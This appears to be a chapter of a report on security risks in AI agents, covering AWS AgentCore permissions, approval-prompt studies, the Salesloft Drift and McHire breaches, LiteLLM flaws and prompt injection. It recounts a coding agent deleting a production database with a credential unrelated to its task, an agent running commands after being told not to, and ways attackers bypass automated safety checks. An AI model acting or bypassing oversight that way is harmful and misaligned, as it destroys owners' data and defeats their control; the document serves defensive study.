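Zenity told AWS about the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the breadth of the default role on 12 January 2026. According to Cornelißen's timeline, which follows Zenity's account, AWS dealt with the two problems at different speeds. On 14 February, it moved newly deployed agents to a stricter version of the metadata service, which made the credentials harder to obtain. On 25 February, it told Zenity that it was working on the underlying cause, but in April it closed the first report as "informative".

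AWS took longer to change the default role. Zenity found it unchanged on 22 June, more than five months after reporting it. By 29 September, the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's central store, and AWS had narrowed other permissions too. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change.

AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told two news sites, CSO Online and The Next Web, that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS does document much of this. It says in its guidance that any code or person inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, and that the roles its command-line tool creates are too broad for real use. It also makes customers responsible for access controls and preventing prompt injection. AWS told Unit 42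 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system".

That reply addresses the charge that AWS hid the danger, but it is a weaker defence of the default itself. According to Unit 42, AWS added the warning about the toolkit's roles only after Unit 42 reported the problem. Unlike a warning, a narrow default also protects customers who don't read about the risk or don't write their own role. AWS eventually narrowed the default role, so a narrower one was evidently practical.

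The researchers attacked an agent they had built and given a tool that could send requests to any address. The demonstration shows what the default settings allowed, but not how many companies had kept those settings or lost data because of them.

### Why products hold more permission than they need

One reason to give a flexible agent broad access is that its tasks are open-ended. Its owner cannot predict every step, and a missing permission may stop the agent halfway through a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In both cases, a single account with access to everything is easier to set up than one whose access changes for each user.

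Organisations also tend to grant permissions once, at set-up, and leave them alone, as in the purchasing case. Somebody complains the same day if a permission is too narrow for the product to work, but one that is too broad causes no visible problem until an attack. The refund agent may have started with access to 30 days of payments. An engineer might have extended this to a year after the agent failed to refund a kettle bought in the spring, and nobody would have had a reason to reduce it again.

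Agents also accumulate permissions that nobody chose to give them. The agencies warn that an agent can inherit a role by accident, and that organisations sometimes share one secret key among several agents. An attacker who steals a shared key gains the permissions of every agent that uses it, and the logs may not show which agent they impersonated.

Broad defaults make all of this worse. The toolkit that Unit 42 studied can create an agent's role, running environment, memory store and program file storage with one command. To make the role work immediately, the toolkit wrote its permissions with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every resource of a given kind. AWS tells customers to replace wildcards with the full name of each resource, which takes more work and requires knowing which resources the agent will use. A team trying out an idea has little reason to do this, but the broad permissions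 are dangerous once the trial becomes the product and keeps its role.

AgentCorruption is weaker evidence for the first premise than it looks, because no agent's task required access to all the other agents. The default role on AgentCore was a configuration mistake, and a supervised agent with the same role would have held the same credentials. Automation still contributes to the problem. A company that automates more work creates more accounts for programs, each with a role that someone has to define and later review. And since nobody has to approve an unattended agent's actions, nobody is likely to notice when it starts using a permission it never needed before.

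### An agent that can only read

Limiting a product to reading data reduces what an attacker inherits, but the product can still expose that data. Suppose the shop takes away the refund agent's power to issue refunds and send emails, but lets it search the order database and answer questions in a chat on the shop's website. An attacker can no longer use it to take money, but one who persuades it to look up another customer's order can read the address in the reply.

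Read-only access therefore prevents changes to the records but does little to keep them secret. Read permission controls who may obtain information but not where it goes next. Dorothy Denning's work on information flow, which *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* cites, addresses the second problem by assigning information to security classes and setting rules for which class may flow into which other. Under such a rule, the agent could be allowed to read an address but not to put it into a stranger's chat window.

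To leak data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to something secret and a way to get it out. The way out is hard to remove, because a product that produces no output is useless. Even without a chat reply, an agent that can only fetch web pages can leak a secret by putting it into the address of a page on the attacker's server, which records the address. Unit 42 found that even AgentCore's sandbox, which is meant to isolate the code it runs, could leak data through the system that looks up internet addresses, because a program can hide information in the names it looks up. Zenity demonstrated a leak from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, that began with a web form for sales enquiries and required no click from the victim.

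Read access can also let an attacker act. If an agent can read stored keys, an attacker can copy them and use whatever permissions they carry. The role in AgentCorruption could fetch the keys to connected services, and those keys might let an attacker change a great deal. Software flaws can have a similar effect. Zenity Labs reports that attackers have used a known flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models, to go from a low-privilege account, which the post's title calls "read-only", to control of the whole server.

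Which records an agent can read therefore matters more for secrecy than the read-only label. Suppose the website requires customers to log in, and the connecting code, rather than the model, restricts each search to the logged-in customer's orders. An attacker who hijacks the chat with words alone can then see only their own orders. The agent has the same kind of permission as before, but the number of customers whose addresses such an attacker can extract falls from 300,000 to none. The database credential needs the same restriction, since an attacker who steals an unrestricted credential can search the database without going through the chat.

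Some tasks require broad permissions. An agent that looks for fraud across all of a shop's orders needs to read every order, so that level of access may be exactly right for the job. But if the agent also reads messages from strangers and can send data outside the company, one successful attack could expose every customer's orders, even if the agent can't change any records.

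## Speed and reach: how much damage is done before someone intervenes

A product's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do through it. How close the attacker gets to that limit depends on how long the attack runs before someone stops it and how many other systems rely on the product. *Detection time* is the time between the first harmful action and someone noticing that something is wrong. Stopping the attack takes longer, because someone then has to find the right account and cut it off.

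Detection time matters in accidents as well as attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, an owner who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about a tenth of the files. But sometimes a single action does all the harm before even a very alert owner can intervene.

### The PocketOS deletion

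PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, erased the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that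 credential to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

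Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane writes that every Railway credential had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Railway had separate off-site copies and used them to recover the data. Farrant reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. The lasting harm was therefore a long outage and a great deal of manual work.

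The accident supports the first two premises of the argument about automation. The agent could reach a credential with standing permission, and no person decided on the deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but, as Crane points out, such instructions are only advisory. Railway also gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, while the same request from a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

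The accident is much weaker evidence about compromise. Nobody attacked PocketOS, so the accident doesn't show how often attackers take over coding agents. The speed wasn't unique to AI either, because a thief with the same credential could have sent the same request from a short script. The accident does show how much harm a compromise could cause, since an attacker who hijacked the agent could have done at least as much damage as the agent did by mistake, and would probably have copied the data before deleting it.

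The agent's "confession", which made the headlines, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. It is a plausible explanation, but the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to Crane's question.

### Why people notice late

A missing database is hard to overlook. Theft and fraud usually leave the product working, so someone has to find them in the logs.

A log typically records which account did what, and when. If the refund agent pays $38 on a false claim, the entry has the same account, tool and kind of amount as a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked. Only the email that prompted the refund is different, and the payment company's log doesn't contain it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that detection software usually learns what is normal for an account, so it tends to miss an intruder using a trusted agent's identity until something plainly abnormal happens.

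Normal behavior is also harder to define for an agent than for a fixed program. The agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output varies and its surroundings change. An agent may also start secondary tasks or create other agents that its operators can't see. Investigating every unfamiliar action will waste most of a security team's time, but tolerating variety makes an attacker harder to detect.

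The agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. Suppose the refund agent writes six log entries for each of its 600 daily emails. A clerk would need ten hours to read one day's 3,600 entries at ten seconds each. Reading only the refund entries would be much quicker, but the clerk would miss an email that gave one customer's address to another. Some tools also run outside the part of the system that the owner monitors, so their actions may never appear in the log.

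### What approval prompts achieve

An *approval prompt* asks a person to decide before the system acts, so stopping a harmful action doesn't depend on detecting it afterwards. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who see frequent prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show how common approval fatigue is.

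Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to test how carefully people read approval prompts. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands.

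| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. Their attention also faded during a session, with refusals of dangerous commands falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and the study's design may have made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer guarding a database her company depends on might read more carefully. The artificial setting is a less convincing explanation for the decline during a session, because it was the same for early and late prompts.

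Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and because people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who don't.

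In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The company says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the check is better than the habitual clicking that often replaces careful review.

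Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of these rules nearly equivalent to allowing anything. According to The Decoder's report on the company's earlier study of agent autonomy, new users let about 20% of sessions run without any approvals, and experienced users grant even more freedom. Experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, according to the same report, though some may be watching the work and interrupting when necessary.

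### Forged and misleading approvals

Approval is useful only if it comes from the person who is supposed to give it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the company Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work inside a web browser. The extension waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but the researchers found that it never checked whether the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and get Claude to read the user's email, documents and calendar.

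Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude reads the material silently. The remaining safeguards therefore had some value, even though a single click was no evidence that the user had consented. A more reliable design would collect approval somewhere that neither the agent nor other software on the same computer can reach, such as on a separate phone.

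Software can also fail to wait for approval. Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to stop the agent from changing anything until the user agrees to its plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode.

A genuine approval can also be based on false information. An agent can write a persuasive explanation of why a dangerous action is safe, so Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before running its automated check on the request. The check is also meant to assess what a command would do, even if the agent has put the dangerous part in a separate file.

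A human approver needs similar protection. Suppose the refund agent sends a clerk a $300 refund to approve, with a note that a manager has already confirmed the damage. That claim may have come from the attacker's email. The connecting code could fetch the order's price, delivery status and refund history and display them next to the request, so that the clerk has facts that didn't come from the model.

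### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Even an inattentive approver has a fair chance of interrupting a long attack. If a clerk has a 13.6% chance of catching each false refund, independently of the others, the chance of missing 20 in a row is 0.864^20, or about 5%. A single destructive request would get past the same clerk 86% of the time. Assuming independence is unrealistic, because someone who believes one false story will probably believe it again, but an action that does all its damage at once is still harder to stop because the approver has only one chance to catch it.

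The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval for such actions, including resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want any request to delete logs to require a person's approval, since an attacker might delete them to hide their other actions.

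The evidence on fatigue gives this advice some support. If attention fades after dozens of prompts, removing routine prompts should leave more attention for the rest. If only the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's data needed approval, a person who would otherwise face 500 requests might see four. Users also appear to take larger decisions more seriously. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, and none of these studies tested whether approvers catch more attacks when prompts are rare.

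The advice is harder to follow when irreversible actions are routine. The refund agent sends hundreds of emails a day and can't take any of them back. The shop could have the connecting code send a reply automatically if it goes to the address on the order and the agent has opened no other customer's records, and hold every other email for a clerk. If 1% of emails failed this test, the clerk would read six a day.

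Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or answering a text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, since an agent can do that too. A text message is stronger, provided the agent can't read it.

Railway chose to delay deletions instead of requiring approval for them. A 48-hour delay doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when the request is made, and it would have been long enough at PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. It works less well when a deletion goes unnoticed, as with an old backup that nobody will look for until next month. It also can't protect secrets, because a thief can copy them without deleting anything.

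### One supplier and hundreds of customers

A compromise can also spread to many organisations through a supplier they share. In 2025, an intruder stole *OAuth tokens* from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft. An OAuth token lets one service act in another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. Customers typically connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers, and Drift held a token for each connection.

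The intruder started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The Record reports that investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced this access to March. The intruder downloaded code, explored the Salesloft and Drift systems and eventually reached Drift's AWS cloud account, where the tokens were stored. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into either account or why it kept the tokens in AWS.

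*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the intruder used the tokens to count the records in customers' Salesforce systems and then export large volumes of them. The stolen data included users' names and contact details, sales records and support cases. The intruder then searched this data for further credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. Google judged that finding these credentials was the main purpose of the theft.

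| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft and announces that it has revoked the email tokens |

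Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is the number exposed, so fewer may have lost data.

One victim was Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. The intruder copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. An analyst who noticed the export after five minutes would have been too late to stop it. The company learned of the breach six days after the theft, three days after Salesloft had cut off the access. Cloudflare had earlier chances to detect the intruder, who spent several days exploring its Salesforce records before taking anything in bulk.

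This intruder also left better clues than a hijacked agent might. The requests came from unfamiliar addresses, many of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Larsen and colleagues published the addresses so that customers could search their logs for them. The intruder had tried to hide the exports by deleting the query jobs, but the logs survived. If an attacker had manipulated a chat agent into running similar queries from its supplier's servers, the addresses would have looked normal.

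Because the customers shared one supplier, Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off access by revoking every customer's tokens at once, without waiting for hundreds of companies to act. This didn't undo the theft or disable the credentials inside the stolen data, so each victim had to search that data for its own credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens there and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

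Google's part of the case also shows the value of narrow permissions. The intruder could use the email tokens to reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisation.

### What AI products add to this danger

Drift was an AI product, but its model plays no part in any published account of the theft. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft told customers a weakness in Drift had not caused the campaign. Salesloft traced the campaign to the GitHub account. An appointment scheduler or an invoicing service that held the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way. The case is good evidence for the argument's third premise, that one compromise can affect many organisations, but that premise applies to all connected software.

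AI products can increase the danger by collecting more access in one place. An assistant is more useful if it can read email, documents and customer records together, while a scheduler needs only a calendar. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agentic systems gather users' prompts, company data and the keys to connected services, which makes them attractive targets. Conventional software can accumulate as much access, so AI products differ from it in degree.

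AI products give attackers another way to use the access. The Drift intruder had to steal tokens, which took months of work inside Salesloft's systems. If a chat product can query a customer's records during a conversation, an attacker might extract data by writing the right message, without holding a token. The supplier might then have no stolen credential to revoke, and would have to switch off the feature or change the product.

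### Agents that accept each other's output

Third, agents often take instructions from other agents. When one agent passes a task or a result to another, the second receives it as text, just as the refund agent receives an email. An attacker who controls the first agent can therefore try to control the second by choosing what the first one writes.

Anthropic explains how a safety check can fail when a main agent delegates work to *subagents*. To determine whether the user authorised an action, the check compares the action with the user's messages. Inside a subagent, however, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. If an attacker has persuaded the main agent to delegate a harmful task, the task will therefore look authorised. To prevent this, Anthropic checks each task before the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still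 available for comparison.

A second check runs when the subagent returns its result, because the subagent may have read a malicious web page while it worked. The check reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the result but still delivers it, so a false alarm doesn't waste useful work. However, the main agent must then decide how much to trust the text, and it is a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

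The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a small error, not an attack, makes planning, retrieval and execution agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce made-up results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious tool and receives harmful instructions from it. The instructions compromise another agent and spread because the agents trust each other, until the attacker obtains sensitive documents. Each step is plausible, but the agencies do not estimate how likely the whole chain is.

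AgentCorruption is the best practical evidence for part of this chain. Researchers used a stolen credential to write instructions directly into other agents' memories. Because they had direct access, the attack showed that planted text can redirect an agent, but it did not show that one hijacked agent will readily persuade another to help.

Certificates and redundant agents give only limited protection against a hijacked agent or poisoned text. The agencies recommend that agents prove their identities to each other with cryptographic certificates, which stops an outsider from impersonating the refund agent. But if an attacker hijacks the real refund agent, its messages will still carry a valid certificate. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This helps with random errors, but copies of the same model may all make the same mistake if they read the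 same poisoned text.

An agent that receives a claim from another agent is safer if it, or the code around it, checks the claim at its source. Suppose the refund agent tells a stock-ordering agent that 400 customers have returned broken kettles and that the shop needs replacements. The code around the ordering agent could count the returns in the warehouse's own records before buying anything. An attacker who controlled only the refund agent could still send a false message but couldn't change the warehouse's records to match. Each check adds a step, so the shop would lose some speed.

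## Ordinary software flaws in AI products

An attacker who wants to use a product's permissions has many ways in that don't involve the model, because most of an AI-powered product is ordinary software. At the kitchen shop, clerks approve large refunds on a web page with a login. The connecting code relies on dozens of free software packages that strangers maintain, and the orders are in a database. A thief who guesses a clerk's password can approve a $300 refund without sending the model any text.

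Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, reports that the public catalogue of software flaws gained 48,196 entries in 2025, and that three old types made up roughly 10,000 of them. In *cross-site scripting*, a website shows visitors a page containing an attacker's code. In *SQL injection*, text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. In *unsafe deserialisation*, a program rebuilds stored data and runs code that an attacker has hidden in it.

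Attackers already exploit ordinary flaws in AI products. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28 (about 6%) were in AI products, such as tools for building models and agents. Attackers broke in through two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, then collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines.

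### The case for fixing ordinary flaws first

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), CISA officials Lai and Spring argue that problems specific to AI are "primarily important" if the rest of the system is already secure. Their example is an *adversarial input*, such as an image altered so that a model misclassifies it, which can make a self-driving car misbehave. An attacker who wants to change the model's output can also do it by taking over the server. Attackers already have established methods for exploiting known flaws in ordinary software, so they have little reason to study the model.

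The argument depends on which route is easier for an attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance each year of getting into a product through an ordinary flaw and a 2% chance of getting in by tricking the model. Making the model impossible to trick would still leave a 10% chance of compromise, while removing the ordinary flaws would cut it to 2%. If the two figures were reversed, the advice would be to protect the model first.

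Lai and Spring expect some problems specific to AI to remain after developers adopt standard security practices. They treat secrecy as a harder case because an outsider may be able to extract training data by querying a model, without breaking into the server. They therefore suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to the data that trained it.

### A guessed password at McHire

McHire is a recruiting website where people applying to work at McDonald's chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site. They recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot was limited to preset replies.

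They then noticed a small login link for Paradox employees that bypassed McDonald's own sign-in system. They logged in with "123456" as both the username and the password. The account belonged to the administrator of a test restaurant, so by itself it exposed no information about real applicants.

A second flaw exposed other applicants' data. When a restaurant opened an applicant's chat, the browser requested it from the server by number. The researchers' own test application was numbered about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server sent them another applicant's name, contact details and a token for logging in as that person. The server did not check whether the test restaurant was allowed to see that applicant. Engineers call this an *insecure direct object reference*. It is a form of *broken access control*, in which a system identifies a user but fails to check what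 that user is allowed to do.

The researchers say the two flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. But Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the records were chat interactions, most of which contained no personal information and had no link to a candidate. The researchers downloaded seven records to confirm the flaw, and five of them included names, email addresses and phone numbers. The 64 million figure is therefore sound as a count of accessible records, which is how Krebs on Security (2025) uses it. The number of people whose details were accessible is probably lower, and Paradox doesn't give it.

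Paradox disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed the second flaw by the next day. It says that only the researchers had logged into the account since 2019, and that its penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system with the owner's permission, had missed the problem. The company also passed two recognised security audits in 2019.

Krebs on Security then found that weak passwords were more common at Paradox than the company had suggested. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox administrator's computer in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords. The administrator had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked, and that at the time of the 2019 audit it had not held contractors to its internal standards.

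The product collected applications from many separately owned restaurants in one system (the researchers say that 90% of McDonald's franchisees used it), so one flaw exposed them all. The model played no part in the exposure, and a plain web form run by the same supplier would have had the same effect.

### Missing permission checks in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a *gateway* between a company's programs and many different AI models. It holds the company's keys to every model provider, which makes it valuable to an attacker. Administrators can give people a read-only role, which should let them see the settings but not change them.

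Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains a flaw that became public on 6 April 2026. The function that changes LiteLLM's settings didn't check whether the caller was an administrator. One setting specifies which file contains the logo for the server's control page. A read-only user could change this to a file of secret keys, request the logo, and receive the keys. The user could also replace the administrator's username and password and log in with the new ones. Zenity carried out the whole attack on its own LiteLLM server.

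The attackers that Zenity observed used a simpler method, mostly looking for owners who had made McHire's mistake. Zenity's decoy servers received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions from 73 internet addresses between February and June. Nearly all carried either no key or a default one from the documentation, such as "sk-1234", and a LiteLLM server whose owner has never set a master key accepts any request. None came from a low-privilege account, although Zenity's summary describes attackers who start from one. The first attempts to change the settings came on 7 April, one day after the flaw became public. The decoys don't show how many real servers the attackers took over.

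Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a separate way to take over a LiteLLM gateway by combining three flaws. An ordinary user could create an access key and declare it valid for every function. With that key, the user could become an administrator and run any code on the server. LiteLLM's outer check trusted the list of functions on the key, and some of the functions behind it relied on that check instead of verifying the user's permissions themselves.

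The researchers then used the gateway to attack a developer who was running Claude Code through it:

1. The developer typed "hello", and the gateway passed the message to the model.
2. The gateway replaced the model's reply with a request to run a command on the developer's computer.
3. Claude Code's automated check asked a model whether the command was safe. This question also went through the gateway, which altered it so that the command appeared to be allowed.
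4. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the researchers remote control of the computer.
5. The gateway removed the traces from the next message to the model.

This attack was a demonstration, and LiteLLM's maker had fixed all three flaws by 25 April. It is also the clearest practical support for Lai and Spring's argument. The attackers did not need to fool the model because they could rewrite its output. The automated check had caught most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, but it gave no protection once its queries passed through a server the attackers controlled.

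### Package names that became commands

Programs often build a command by inserting outside text into a template. If the text contains characters with a special meaning, part of it may run as a separate command. AWS made this mistake in the *software development kit* for AgentCore, which is ready-made code for building agents on its platform. One of the kit's functions installs software packages in the sandbox where an agent runs code. It inserted each package name into an installation command and passed the result to a *shell*, a program that carries out typed commands.

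*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes how AWS needed two attempts to fix the function. The original version rejected names containing any of five dangerous characters, but it allowed line breaks. The shell therefore ran a name consisting of "pandas", a line break and a command as two commands. In April 2026, AWS replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern that every name had to match, but the pattern accepted almost anything inside square brackets, where a package's optional extras go. Sergio Garcia, the researcher at the security company BeyondTrust who had found the first flaw, put a command inside the brackets, and the shell ran that too. In July, AWS tightened the pattern and began to quote each name so that the shell treats it as plain text.

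An attacker might not need a second command. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), its June bulletin on the first flaw, warns that a crafted name could make the installer fetch packages from a server outside AWS's control or read files in the sandbox. BeyondTrust published the full details of both flaws on 28 September.

The flaws were serious only in some set-ups. Mascellino reports that an attacker could reach AWS credentials only if they could influence a package name and the customer was using an old version of the kit and had given the sandbox its own role. The sandbox's isolation held throughout. The role's permissions determined what an attacker could do next, as in the AgentCorruption attack.

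An agent gives an attacker new ways to supply the package name, because the name may come from something the agent has read, such as a list of required packages in a stranger's code. The attacker can use prompt injection to make the model request a package with a crafted name, which the ordinary flaw then turns into a command. AWS now tells customers not to give the function any model-generated package name.

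The same mistake could affect the refund agent. Suppose a customer gives their order number as "1042 OR 1=1", and the model correctly copies this into its search request. If the connecting code pastes the text into a database command, the database looks for orders where the number is 1042 or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every order in the shop. The connecting code could prevent this by accepting only digits, while a better model wouldn't reliably prevent it.

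### Files that run code when someone opens them

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, and developers often download one from a public website instead of training their own. Some model file formats, such as Python's *pickle*, also store instructions for rebuilding the program's data, which the computer follows as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that copies the computer's credentials to another server. If the attacker leaves the numbers unchanged, the model works normally and its owner has no reason to suspect it.

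Cisco Talos counts this flaw, known as unsafe deserialisation, among the old ones that persist. Lai and Spring include it among the everyday weaknesses that discussions of AI tend to overlook, and say that software that reads model files should protect against untrusted code. The refund agent's main model doesn't expose the shop to this flaw, because another company hosts it. But if an engineer downloaded a small model to filter spam from the support mailbox, any code hidden in the file would run with the filter's access to the mail.

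Project configuration files can cause the same problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q Developer, the company's AI coding assistant. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. Programmers regularly open other people's projects just to read them, so many would not expect opening one to run commands.

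### A tampered release of Amazon Q

Attackers can also reach a product's users by changing the product before its maker ships it. In July 2025, someone did this to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Amazon kept the extension's code in a public GitHub repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built new versions used a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and added code to the repository, and the next release automatically included it.

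Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Nobody noticed until security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July, so the altered version was available for six days.

The attacker used an old route to deliver an instruction to an AI tool. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the attacker's code was written to start Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems.

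The attacker didn't need AI to do damage, because code that runs on a programmer's computer can delete files by itself. But with a prompt, the attacker didn't have to know in advance which cloud resources each victim had or how to delete them, because the tool could work that out. An instruction in plain English may also get past a scanner that looks for destructive commands. A prompt is less reliable than an ordinary script, though, because the model might have refused or misunderstood it.

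This case began with an ordinary failure of least privilege in the product's build system. Automation increased the possible harm because many users had installed a tool that could act with their access to files and cloud accounts.

### Products whose ordinary parts are sound

McHire and LiteLLM fit Lai and Spring's claim well. The researchers who examined McHire first tried to get in through its chatbot, Olivia, and failed. They then got in with an easily guessed password, so securing Olivia better would not have protected the applicants.

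The claim is much weaker when a product's ordinary parts are secure but its model reads text from strangers. In *Grand Theft Atlas*, which Zenity Labs summarises, researchers hijacked OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, by planting one comment on the social network X. The browser sent deceptive messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card. An attacker has no reason to break into OpenAI's or Amazon's servers instead, because that is far harder than posting a comment on X, which almost anyone can do.

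Some attacks combine the two kinds of weakness. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges prompt injection problems in two of the company's coding tools. If a user with an open chat had the tool read a malicious file, instructions hidden in the file could lead it to misuse commands such as "find", which it could run without approval. The instructions exploited the model, but the list of commands that needed no approval was an ordinary design decision, which AWS could have corrected without changing the model.

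Lai and Spring wrote when few products took actions on their own, and their example is a model that classifies images. If an attacker only wants a wrong answer from such a model, taking over a badly protected server is a reasonable alternative to tricking the model. The refund agent is different because anyone can reach the model directly by writing to its public mailbox. Even if the shop installed every update, used strong passwords and checked every database request, the agent would still read the attacker's email.

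Their advice to fix ordinary flaws first still makes sense. An attacker who controls the server can get around almost any protection for the model, as the LiteLLM demonstration showed. Securing the server also limits the damage an attacker can do by feeding text to the model. Ordinary flaws also tend to have known and complete fixes, such as updating a package. But for an agent that reads public text, AI-specific problems matter from the first day, whether or not the rest of the product is secure.

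### AI finds ordinary flaws faster

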